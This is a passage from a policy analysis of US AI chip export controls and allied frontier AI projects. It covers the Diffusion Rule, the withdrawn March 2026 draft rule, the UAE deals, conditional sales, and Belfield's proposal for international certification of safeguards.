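Hiscott's main objection is that selling chips does not secure customers for American models, and she thinks the 5G comparison fails for this reason. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software because the two are tightly integrated. AI chips are general-purpose, so the buyer can train or run any model on them.

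Her best evidence comes from China. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models released in 2024, so Nvidia's success there helped create rivals to American models. She adds that many companies and governments prefer open models, which they can adapt and run privately, and that most of the best open models are Chinese. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many Western users run it on American chips. Mistral, which buys Nvidia's chips and competes with OpenAI, is a smaller European example.

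Hiscott also argues that exports can slow American developers down, because they are short of chips and compete with foreign buyers for them. Dean Ball, who was the main staff author of the export order and has since left the government, argues in *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"* that in the longer run, foreign demand would give TSMC a reason to keep expanding production in the United States. Both can be right, because an order for 3 million chips might eventually lead to new factories, but until they opened, many of the chips would come from a supply that American labs also want.

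Ball largely agrees with Hiscott on the central point. He warns that the government could subsidise data centres abroad, only for their owners to use them to "run models from China or elsewhere". He would call this "a strategic loss", even though more American chips would have been sold.

Ball's answer is to sell chips, models and services together, which is why the order defines a package by its layers. His favourite example is OpenAI for Countries, under which OpenAI works with governments to build local data centres that run its models. In his simplified description, Nvidia supplies the chips, Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle operates it, and OpenAI provides the model and the applications. The programme also includes a planned fund for local start-ups that build on OpenAI's models. Ball expects advanced AI to behave like an operating system, which becomes more valuable as more people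 use it and build for it. If he is right, countries that adopt American models early will find it hard to switch to others.

This answers Hiscott only if buyers choose the package. In December 2025 she observed that most deals announced so far had been for hardware alone, often with no public conditions. The programme does not stop a French company from ordering chips directly from Nvidia. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal requires, rather than the full stack. A sale of chips alone to an allied frontier project might therefore qualify for American government support, if it passed the department's national security and foreign policy review.

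Hiscott would rather rent out chips in data centres in the United States or closely allied countries. The American operators could check their customers and stop forbidden uses, such as a training run large enough to produce a frontier model. She is less worried about close allies than about other buyers. But an allied project would not be under its own control if American operators could halt its largest training runs.

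### When the ally wants its own model

A full-stack package is designed for allies that will use American models, but an allied frontier project is meant to replace those models. Of the five layers in the executive order, the project would need the hardware and perhaps some of the security. It would build its own model, and allied companies would build applications on it. The project would therefore buy hardware, the layer that gives the United States the least lasting influence, and use it to compete in the layers where Ball expects customers to stay.

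Ball's idea of sovereignty is narrower. He accepts that governments want critical AI services to run in data centres inside their borders, and wants to "meet them halfway" by building those centres. In *America's AI Exports Program*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly proposes local infrastructure and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. These measures address worries about where data is and who can read it, but they do not help a country that fears losing access to the model. A local data centre would not have kept Anthropic's best models available when the company withdrew them in June 2026.

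*America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that allied governments do not have to choose between their own industrial champions and the American offer, because allied companies can join the American consortia. Its examples are a German cybersecurity firm, a Japanese data-centre manufacturer and a British cloud provider, none of which makes models. Even if Mistral joined as a model supplier, it would be a partner in an American-led package rather than an independent frontier lab.

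The government's stated aims do not settle whether a successful allied model would be good for the United States. In its call for proposals, the Commerce Department says it wants to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and to reduce the world's dependence on technology from adversaries. A French model as good as the best American one would weaken American leadership, but it would also give the world another alternative to Chinese models. Krishnan's equation has the same problem, because the project would increase the American share of the chip market but reduce its share of the model market.

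The researchers who support exports have addressed such projects more directly than the White House advisers have. Winter-Levy and Leicht wrote *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) with Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. They want the United States to become "the default supplier of AI to the world", starting with treaty allies and important countries in the Global South. But they count "chip deals for sovereignty projects unlikely to succeed" among the deals that put short-term sales ahead of lasting ties. To steer allies towards better deals, they propose coordination among exporters, diplomacy and financing, none of which requires the government to refuse anyone chips.

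Washington wants to sell complete packages, make large sales now and keep its customers for years, but Leicht explains in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* why these goals are hard to achieve together. The governments that are ready to spend, including those of France, Germany and South Korea, often want chips they can control without an American operator, as in the EU's gigafactories. American companies that sell them only chips earn money but gain little lasting influence, while those that insist on the full package may lose the sale. Leicht also fears that a country whose own project fails will be more open to Chinese offers.

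He suggests giving allies some freedom within the American system. For example, they could take over part of a data centre after a few years, once its chips were out of date, or use it to run open models. He thinks clauses that forbid Chinese technology, like the one in the United Arab Emirates' deal, are important for untrustworthy buyers, but he would use them sparingly with allies, who might take offence. These concessions could satisfy a government that wants some control over its data centres, but not a frontier project, which needs the newest chips immediately.

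In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht makes the corresponding case to the allies. He advises them to buy from several suppliers, so that no company can easily raise prices or cut their supply, and to keep some secure computing power at home for national security. He admits that nothing fully protects an importer from being cut off. He warns that if American companies do not make an acceptable offer, allies may pursue "ill-fated sovereignty ambitions", which would hurt the allies most but also cost the United States export sales.

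Leicht's argument depends on the ally's frontier AI project failing. If it fails, the United States has sold many chips and the ally has wasted its money, so Washington has little reason to do more than offer the ally something better. If it succeeds, American labs lose customers to a rival whose models were trained on American chips, and Washington loses some of its influence over who can use the best models. In that case, the remaining arguments for unlimited sales are that an ally is not an adversary and that the chips bring in revenue.

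## The case for selling to allies on conditions

If a successful allied project would take customers from American labs and reduce Washington's influence, the US government could still sell chips to allies but make large orders conditional on security commitments, investment in the United States or support for American policy. President Trump is sympathetic to this approach because he sees chip exports as a bargaining tool with other governments, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

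### Chips as a bargaining asset

The Carnegie Endowment set out the reasoning shortly before Trump's second term, after dozens of interviews with officials, companies and researchers. It described a strategy of control, which keeps advanced AI within a small club of US allies, and a strategy of diffusion, which spreads American technology as quickly as possible. It placed a "strategy of leverage" between the two, in which Washington negotiates separate terms with each buyer. Many governments want American chips and have few other sources, so if the United States lets companies sell freely, it gives up concessions it could have won. Supporters want to bargain soon, because American leverage will shrink as Chinese factories produce more chips.

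Supporters of conditional sales disagree about which conditions to set. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, both AI policy researchers, would ask only for measures that make AI safer. A buyer might have to protect model weights from theft, report AI incidents, check who rents its computing power and register where its chips are. Their proposals mostly concern the largest clusters and exempt small purchases. Other supporters would sell chips in return for a much wider range of concessions, including a break with Huawei, a smaller trade imbalance, votes at the United Nations or military bases.

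Heim and O'Keefe's version suits an allied frontier project better because its security condition makes the project's weights harder for China to steal, which a vote at the United Nations would not do. The condition costs little compared with a $500 billion budget.

Carnegie's argument mostly concerned countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and India, whose interests only partly match America's. Even under the strategy of control, the United States would supply chips to close allies. Bargaining with France or Japan over chips goes further, and in early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have allowed it.

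### The draft rule of March 2026

The draft became public on 5 March. It would have required companies to get American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Axios reported that the text was 129 pages long and was the sixth version. The department had already sent it to the White House budget office, which collects other agencies' comments on new rules.

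The requirements grew with the number of chips, counted in Nvidia GB300s, an advanced Blackwell model. The table combines Reuters reporting by Alper and Nellis, which drew on a government document, with Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

| Chips | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Quick review, or no licence at all if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
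| Up to 100,000 | Clearance before the licence application, disclosure of the buyer's business and assurances from its government |
| Up to 200,000 | The same, with possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more, run by one company in one country | Talks between governments on security, and investment in American AI infrastructure |

The accounts differ on the conditions for the largest purchases. Alper and Nellis wrote that officials were considering requiring investment or security guarantees, while Tom's Hardware described both as necessary. For a very large buyer, the difference could be worth more than $100 billion.

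The rule was a sharp change from the Biden administration's aim of letting the closest allies buy chips without limit. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help stop chips from reaching China. But he thought its licence requirements were too broad, and that their worldwide scope raised the concern that the administration wanted "negotiation leverage with allies".

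The Commerce Department confirmed on the same day that it was discussing new rules. It denied that it was bringing back the AI Diffusion Rule and said it might formalise the approach it took in its Middle East agreements. But a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0".

On 13 March the department withdrew the draft. The official notice gave no reason, Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). In a later version of the story, an official said the text "was always a draft", and a former official said the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration. The White House's comments to Axios fit that explanation. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no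 longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

### What the Gulf states and the EU agreed to

The agreements the department wanted to formalise date from Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. The UAE and the United States planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic policy, estimates that this is enough capacity for 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati AI company G42. In return, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years and to match the value of the chips it received dollar for dollar, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

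Washington approved the chip exports in stages. BIS issued the first Nvidia licences nearly five months after the agreement, once the UAE had concrete plans for its investments, and none of them covered G42. In November 2025 G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each received permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The details of those requirements are not public. G42 had earlier promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain had promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia also agreed to invest in the United States, and its government had to give Washington assurances.

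In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into country group A:5, which also contains France and Japan. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and said that the country had reaffirmed its promise to match investment in American AI data centres. But the UAE's terms differ from France's, because only its government and a list of approved companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, named the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 among those approved, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI.

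*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the two Emirati companies to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. The law firm Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule does not define that phrase. It expects the arrangement to become the template for other strategic partners.

Separate deals also allow for favouritism. BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a buyer has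 kept its commitments. In October 2026 the Emirati ambassador said that investment was ahead of its first-year targets, but he did not disclose the targets or an itemised total, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

The EU's chip pledge is much looser. In an August 2025 joint trade statement, the EU said it "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips and plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements are in place. At the price Mistral paid, $40 billion would buy about 665,000 chips, close to the number the EU wants for its gigafactories. But CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* found that the purchases could extend well past 2028. To finish by 2028, the EU would need a much larger budget or have to count chips that member states buy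 themselves.

The news site EUbusiness complained that the statement made Europe's access to chips depend on American goodwill. In practice, the statement changed little for European buyers. Mistral, for example, could order its chips without waiting for Brussels to adopt security requirements.

The UAE accepted strict terms because it could not get the chips otherwise. France can already buy them, so it has no reason to accept such terms. To bargain with France in the same way, Washington would first have to take that access away by imposing a licence requirement, as the March draft would have done.

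### Three million chips under the draft rule

Suppose the draft had taken effect and Leicht's allied project ordered its 3 million chips. If one company ran them all in one country, the order would be fifteen times the threshold for the strictest requirements. The host government would have to negotiate with Washington, and the project would probably have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

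The project would have to spread its chips over at least sixteen countries to avoid the strictest requirements, which started at 200,000 chips per country. An even split over fifteen would put exactly 200,000 in each, while a split over sixteen would put 187,500 in each. With sixteen hosts, the project would avoid the investment condition, but it would need clearance and government assurances in every one of them, and American officials might visit the sites. Leicht's proposed coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia has 29 countries, so it could provide sixteen hosts.

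This would work only if BIS counted each country separately. It is unclear from the published accounts whether BIS would have added up a single company's sites, but it had good reason to. The project would have to link its sites to train one model on all 3 million chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote access already counts linked data centres together. The exemption for small installations would not help the project, because it required software that prevents linking.

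The reported draft set no ratio for the investment. Tom's Hardware applied the UAE's one-for-one terms and concluded that chips would cost foreign buyers twice as much. For Leicht's project, matching only the spending on chips, about $180 billion at Mistral's price, would raise the budget from $500 billion to about $680 billion.

The UAE's obligation may be broader than that. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the country would pay for American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful" as its own. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, likewise promised to match in the United States what the company builds at home, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. On those terms, the allied project would have to pay for a second set of chips and data centres, which at Leicht's prices would cost $275–300 billion and bring the total to $775–800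 billion.

These sums overstate the real cost, because the project would get assets in return. If it invested $180 billion in American data centres and later sold them for 80% of that, the condition would cost it $36 billion plus financing. But allied governments would still have to raise all the money at the start and explain to voters why they were building data centres in the United States.

### Would conditions hold the project back?

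An investment condition would work mostly as a tax. Governments that can find $500 billion for a frontier model might also find $680 billion, and they would then have all the chips they wanted. The condition could still help American labs stay ahead. At Leicht's prices, the extra $180 billion would pay for 1.8 to 2 million more chips in the United States and the data centres to house them. But American companies already spend enormous sums and are short of chips and places to put them, so allied money might replace some of their own spending without adding much capacity.

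Security conditions would not hold the project back much either, since it would need to protect its weights anyway.

Conditions on ownership and control are different, because an allied project that accepted the terms set for the UAE, or had to become an American company, would no longer give its members a model of their own. Sacks said American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority" of the computing power in the UAE. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and said only data centres run by approved American operators would qualify, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The Abu Dhabi campus could eventually hold almost as many chips as Leicht's project, but the Emiratis would control only a small part of them.

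Washington could also hold the project back by approving its orders slowly. If it approved 500,000 chips a year, the rate planned for the UAE, 3 million chips would take six years to arrive, whereas Leicht hopes the project will deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for its first licence, and Leicht estimates that a delay of that length would add at least $100 billion to an allied project's cost.

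Leicht's estimate is much higher than the usual cost of delaying a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, each year of delay would cost Leicht's 5-to-6-gigawatt project $25–30 billion. Carnegie modelled the finances of a commercial data centre, while Leicht included the cost of catching up with labs that keep improving. If Leicht is closer to the truth, slow licensing could damage the project more than a one-for-one investment condition.

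### When the terms keep changing

Critics object that buyers will look for other suppliers if Washington keeps changing its terms. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026), writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, say it is unclear whether the controls are meant to serve national security, raise revenue or help American industry. They note that Trump said in November 2025 that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be reserved for American companies. About two weeks later, his government approved the sale of up to 70,000 of them to G42 and Humain. Calcara and Meyers warn that too many one-sided measures add to Europe's desire to depend less on American suppliers.

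Carnegie saw similar risks in using chips as leverage. If the United States overestimates how badly other countries need its chips, it can lose both the sale and the partner. Emirati sources said that China had used American licensing delays as evidence that Washington was arrogant and unreliable. One industry source also feared that chip quotas would become a "trustometer", showing every country how much Washington trusted it compared with its neighbours. An ally that got worse terms than the UAE would probably take offence.

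Supporters of conditional sales can reply that buyers have accepted US conditions and delays because the alternatives are poor. In 2025 Huawei offered potential Emirati customers a few thousand older-generation chips and remote access to better systems in China, but the offer attracted little interest. The UAE waited fourteen months after its agreement for licence-free access and kept its investment pledge throughout.

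However, the UAE is an imperfect guide to how allies would behave. It wanted to host American companies, and OpenAI is the main tenant of its new campus. Members of an allied frontier project would be building it to avoid relying on American decisions, and each new condition would give them another reason to do so.

Washington could answer part of the objection by publishing its terms in advance and keeping them the same for every ally. That would be fairly easy for the security measures that Heim and O'Keefe propose, since France and Japan can protect model weights in much the same way. It would be harder for investment terms, because a government that uses chips as leverage wants to get as much as it can from each buyer.

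## The case for controlling large clusters everywhere

Some supporters of chip controls care more about what a buyer can build with the chips than about what the United States can get for them. A model that can help a terrorist make a biological weapon is dangerous whether a company trained it in Texas, Provence or Malaysia, because a thief could steal it in any of those places. On this view, the controls should depend on a cluster's size and security as well as its location.

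The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 reflects this view most fully. It would have limited large clusters in most of the world, but placed few restrictions on the closest US allies.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. It worried most about theft of the models' weights, because anyone who steals them can copy the model anywhere and remove its safeguards more easily. BIS saw some risk even when the buyer had passed its checks and was in an allied country with strong export controls, and it thought the risk might be greatest for the most advanced models.

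BIS also wanted the largest clusters and the newest weights to spread in stages, so that governments would have time to study each generation of models and develop protections before more countries had those models. The Biden administration had a competitive aim too. The White House argued in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States must not "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

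The rule required a licence to send the top class of chip to any country, and then treated buyers differently depending on where they came from:

- **Eighteen favoured allies.** These were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Their companies could buy chips for use in these countries without a licence or a cap.
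- **The middle tier.** This was most of the world, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Yemen. Each country could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, which equals about 50,000 H100s.
- **China, Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.** BIS kept its presumption of denial.

The caps limited total processing power, so they allowed fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculated that 50,000 H100s equalled about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s.

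Middle-tier companies could get more chips by becoming "validated end users", meaning buyers that BIS had vetted. Each could own up to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in a given country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS chose these limits to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to require, so middle-tier countries could train almost any model except a frontier one.

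Companies from the United States and the eighteen allies could apply for a broader status that let them build in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits mostly matched where the industry had already built. CSIS cited data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the United States already had more than half of AI data-centre capacity, and that the United States and the allies together had more than three quarters.

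Trusted companies had to meet strict security standards. CSIS counted 19 requirements, which covered vetting staff, transporting chips, keeping records and disposing of old equipment. The strictest protected model weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the system.

Finally, the rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS exempted open models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The requirement also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips under US jurisdiction. A French company that trained a frontier model in Marseille on Nvidia chips would have had to follow American rules when sending the weights to another country.

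### What France and Poland could have bought

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and two companies each wanted the 3 million Blackwell-class chips in Leicht's design. One is headquartered in France and the other in Poland, and neither has a foreign parent.

The French company could have bought all 3 million chips for sites in France. It would have had to sign a one-time certification that it would get BIS's permission before passing the chips to companies outside the favoured group, or renting them to such companies for training controlled models. Its supplier would have sent the certification to BIS, because the order was far above the reporting threshold of 253 million TPP, or about 7,000 B200s. The certification would not have restricted what the French company could train for itself.

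The Polish company would have had far fewer options at home:

| Route | Limit | Equivalent in B200s | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per company per year | About 750 a year | 0.02% a year |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP for all of Poland until the end of 2027 | About 22,000 | 0.7% |
| Ordinary licences, with security assurances from the Polish government | Up to 1.58 billion TPP for all of Poland | About 44,000 | 1.5% |
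| Trusted status | 5.06 billion TPP per company in Poland by 2027 | About 141,000 | 4.7% |

Even with trusted status, the company would have had less than a twentieth of the chips it wanted. Part of the gap exists because BIS estimated the size of a training cluster, while Leicht counted all the chips a lab needs. But BIS meant to keep companies like this one a generation behind, so the rule would have made it a fast follower at best.

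Poland's best option would have been to join the French project. Once the French company gained trusted status, it could have put up to 7% of its chips in Poland, or 210,000 if it owned 3 million. That is more than a Polish company could have had there under its own name.

However, the control on weights would have made a joint project awkward. The French company could have sent its weights to partners in the other favoured countries if they stored them securely, but BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to a licence for sending them to a partner headquartered in Poland. Poland and Luxembourg, two founders of the European Future AI Initiative, were in the middle tier. If the initiative had trained a closed frontier model under this rule, institutions in those two countries could have used it over the internet, but they would have needed an American licence to hold a copy and would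 have been unlikely to get one.

The project could have avoided the licence by publishing the weights for everyone, including China. CSIS warned that the rule gave developers an incentive to do so. BIS exempted open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks and that the best of them were weaker than the best closed models. The second reason would no longer have held once a frontier model was openly published, but the rule had no provision for controlling such a model.

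### Why the rule left the allied question open

The rule treated the French company more leniently than its rationale would suggest. A Polish company that wanted 100,000 B200s had to meet detailed security standards, while a French company could install 3 million at home with a signed promise about who else would use them. If the danger grows with cluster size, the French cluster needed more protection.

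BIS exempted the eighteen allies because their governments had measures against diversion, and because it expected their companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting France with chips, but they are about the country as a whole rather than any particular cluster. They also leave open whether BIS would have welcomed a French model as good as the best American one. No ally was close to building such a model in January 2025, so BIS could exempt them all without settling that question.

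A consistent version of the rule would require a licence for frontier-sized clusters in allied countries too. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) considers a much harsher policy, under which Washington would drastically limit chip exports to every country to keep an American monopoly. Carnegie thought this would hurt American companies, because they need electricity from countries such as Canada, Norway and Australia to expand quickly and would lose foreign customers if they could not build data centres abroad.

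These objections are much weaker against a licence requirement for a handful of the largest clusters. American cloud companies could still build in Norway if they met the security conditions, and ordinary European buyers would notice no change. A frontier project would have to accept inspections and meet security standards. But a government with the power to demand security measures can also refuse the licence for other reasons.

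### Seventeen EU countries in the middle tier

The rule split the EU, because only ten of its members were among the eighteen favoured allies. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations" and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk", according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025).

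The split would have caused practical problems because EU countries share much of their computing infrastructure. Five of the nine supercomputers that the EU's joint programme had commissioned were in middle-tier countries: Bulgaria, Czechia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Slovenia. Greece, Hungary and Poland were due to host three more. A German company would also have needed American permission to pass its chips on to a Polish one, although both are in the EU's single market.

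Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business that he could not imagine why Germany would be exempt but not Luxembourg. He also warned that a future administration could extend the restrictions to the favoured countries, and that even data centres that already had their chips would need new ones within about three years. Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, called the controls "very good news" because he hoped they would push governments to invest in European chips.

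Poland and the Baltic states had particular reason to feel slighted, since they had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CSIS suspected that Washington had also judged how well each country could enforce controls on re-exports. It accepted that few middle-tier countries would have reached the frontier anyway, but thought telling them "you are not allowed to try" would cause much more resentment. Carnegie recommended adding the whole EU, Iceland, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, because they posed little risk of smuggling and were important markets.

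That change would have removed most of the European objections. It would also have made the rule even less relevant to an allied frontier project, because every EU country could then have bought as many chips as France.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would "stymie American innovation", as quoted in the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The bureau promised a much simpler replacement that it said would secure American dominance in AI.

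The complaints about the burden on American companies did not address whether a very large cluster is dangerous in the wrong hands, and diversion remained a problem. Carnegie had predicted that if Washington controlled smuggling hotspots one at a time, smugglers would move to other countries. BIS took roughly this piecemeal approach in November 2026, when it added five countries to its licence requirement and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

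### Chips only for countries with certified safeguards

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a different kind of worldwide control a few months before the Diffusion Rule. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he argued that a country should be able to import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international body had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

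Belfield borrowed the idea from nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards for nuclear material and inspects whether countries follow them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts its members' exports of such material to countries that do not comply. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT.

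To qualify, a country would need to know about every frontier training run on its territory and be able to stop an unsafe one. Belfield expects national rules to develop gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run. Later, they would have to assess its risks, protect the weights, let auditors check how their data centres were used, and submit models to independent tests before release.

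The chip agreement would also develop in stages. Chip companies would first record every sale of an advanced chip in a shared registry, and inspectors would check whether a random sample of the chips were where they should be. Later chips would have built-in controls. Some controls could verify a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responded to a signal, and others would slow or disable the chip unless an outside party kept renewing its approval. In the last stage, members would stop selling to countries outside the agreement.

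Belfield thinks the agreement could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need only those five to start. A country could not get around it by stockpiling chips, because they would soon be out of date. Ordinary buyers would barely notice, since the agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 chips.

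This proposal is clearer about allied projects than the Diffusion Rule was. France and Poland could each buy 3 million chips if they had certified regulation, without having to invest in the United States or stay a year behind. The remaining threat to an allied project's independence would come from chips that needed outside approval to keep working. If the United States alone gave that approval, it could halt the project at will. Belfield also describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it. If American labs had to use them too, France and the United States could in principle block each other's runs.

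Belfield acknowledges that countries without access would try to smuggle chips or make their own, and would resent a system that divided the world into those who may build frontier AI and those who may not. He also acknowledges that China would see the agreement as hostile. He replies that the existing controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to regain access. That reply works for China, which already faces the controls, but not for allies, who can buy chips freely now and would face a new condition.

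Any such agreement would also need inspectors who could tell what a cluster was doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart found that governments could start inspecting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most of the more advanced methods would take years to develop. Cheating is hardest to detect when a government spreads a secret training run over many small data centres. A French project with 3 million chips and a cooperative government would be much easier to inspect.

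Scher and Thiergart also give a reason to limit the number of countries with frontier AI, even if those countries are safe. If export controls and good security kept frontier AI inside the United States, the federal government could regulate all of it by domestic law, at least for a while. If France also had a frontier lab, any limit on dangerous development would need French agreement. Someone who believes that governments may soon have to slow AI down together could therefore oppose even a well-protected French project. Still, two close allies should find it easier to agree than the United States and China would.

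### Who would certify the United States?

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS set security conditions for chips and model weights abroad but no comparable standard for companies training models in the United States, even though American labs had the most valuable weights to steal. Belfield cites a 2024 assessment by the research organisation RAND, which defined five levels of security for model weights. No AI company had reached the third level, which is needed to stop criminal gangs or a company's own employees from stealing a model, and only the top levels protect against a determined state. If BIS had aimed only to reduce danger, it would have started by setting security standards for American labs.

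In Belfield's plan, the International AI Agency would judge the United States by the same standards as everyone else, and the United States might not have passed. Belfield counted President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the start of American frontier regulation, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, that covers the most powerful general-purpose models. If certification depended on having such a law, a French project could have a stronger claim to the chips than an American one.

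Enforcing a decision against the United States would be harder still, and much harder than enforcing one against France. Nvidia is American, so other members could punish a failed American inspection only through their own suppliers. Taiwan could stop TSMC from delivering finished chips, and the Netherlands could stop ASML from supplying and servicing the machines that make them. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for defence, and it is hard to imagine them cutting off American labs over a missing risk assessment.

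American companies might also resist inspections. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI labs also guard their methods closely. Belfield suggests limiting inspectors to randomly chosen chips and racks, so that they learn whether anyone has tampered with the equipment but not how a lab trains its models.

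An ally could reasonably judge the conditions by whether they are reciprocal. If French and American officials could inspect each other's clusters under the same rules, the conditions would plausibly be about safety. But France would have good reason to suspect the US government of wanting to protect American labs from competition if only American officials had that right.

### One allied project under American leadership

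Belfield's other proposal is for the United States, its allies and the leading companies to pool their money and chips in a single partnership to train frontier models, which would avoid rival projects. He compares it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and received access according to how much they contributed. He points out that the F-35 also became notorious for delays and overspending.

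Belfield ranked this partnership against a purely private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He put it first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low risk of misuse and avoiding a race with other countries. It came second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements and depend heavily on the claim that allies would restrain the United States. He argues that a government would find it harder to hide a dangerous training run, or plan a surprise attack using AI, if it had to keep the support of several partners.

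But the allies would have little formal power. Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions after informing or consulting them. The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security. A member that disagreed could leave, but the chips would stay. Belfield himself notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

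The partnership could still appeal to a country that mainly wants frontier models to be safe, or wants a share of the benefits at a lower price. It would do much less for a country that fears losing access if US policy changes. Belfield thinks allies might threaten to build their own project to get better terms, but he regards such a project as their second choice.

Belfield suggests that if the partnership succeeded, chip companies could give it priority over other buyers, and eventually sell the newest chips only to it for a set period. This would restrict American labs as well as foreign ones. A French project that stayed outside the partnership would then have to use older chips or find a supplier that the partnership did not control.

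## Would a refused buyer make its own chips?

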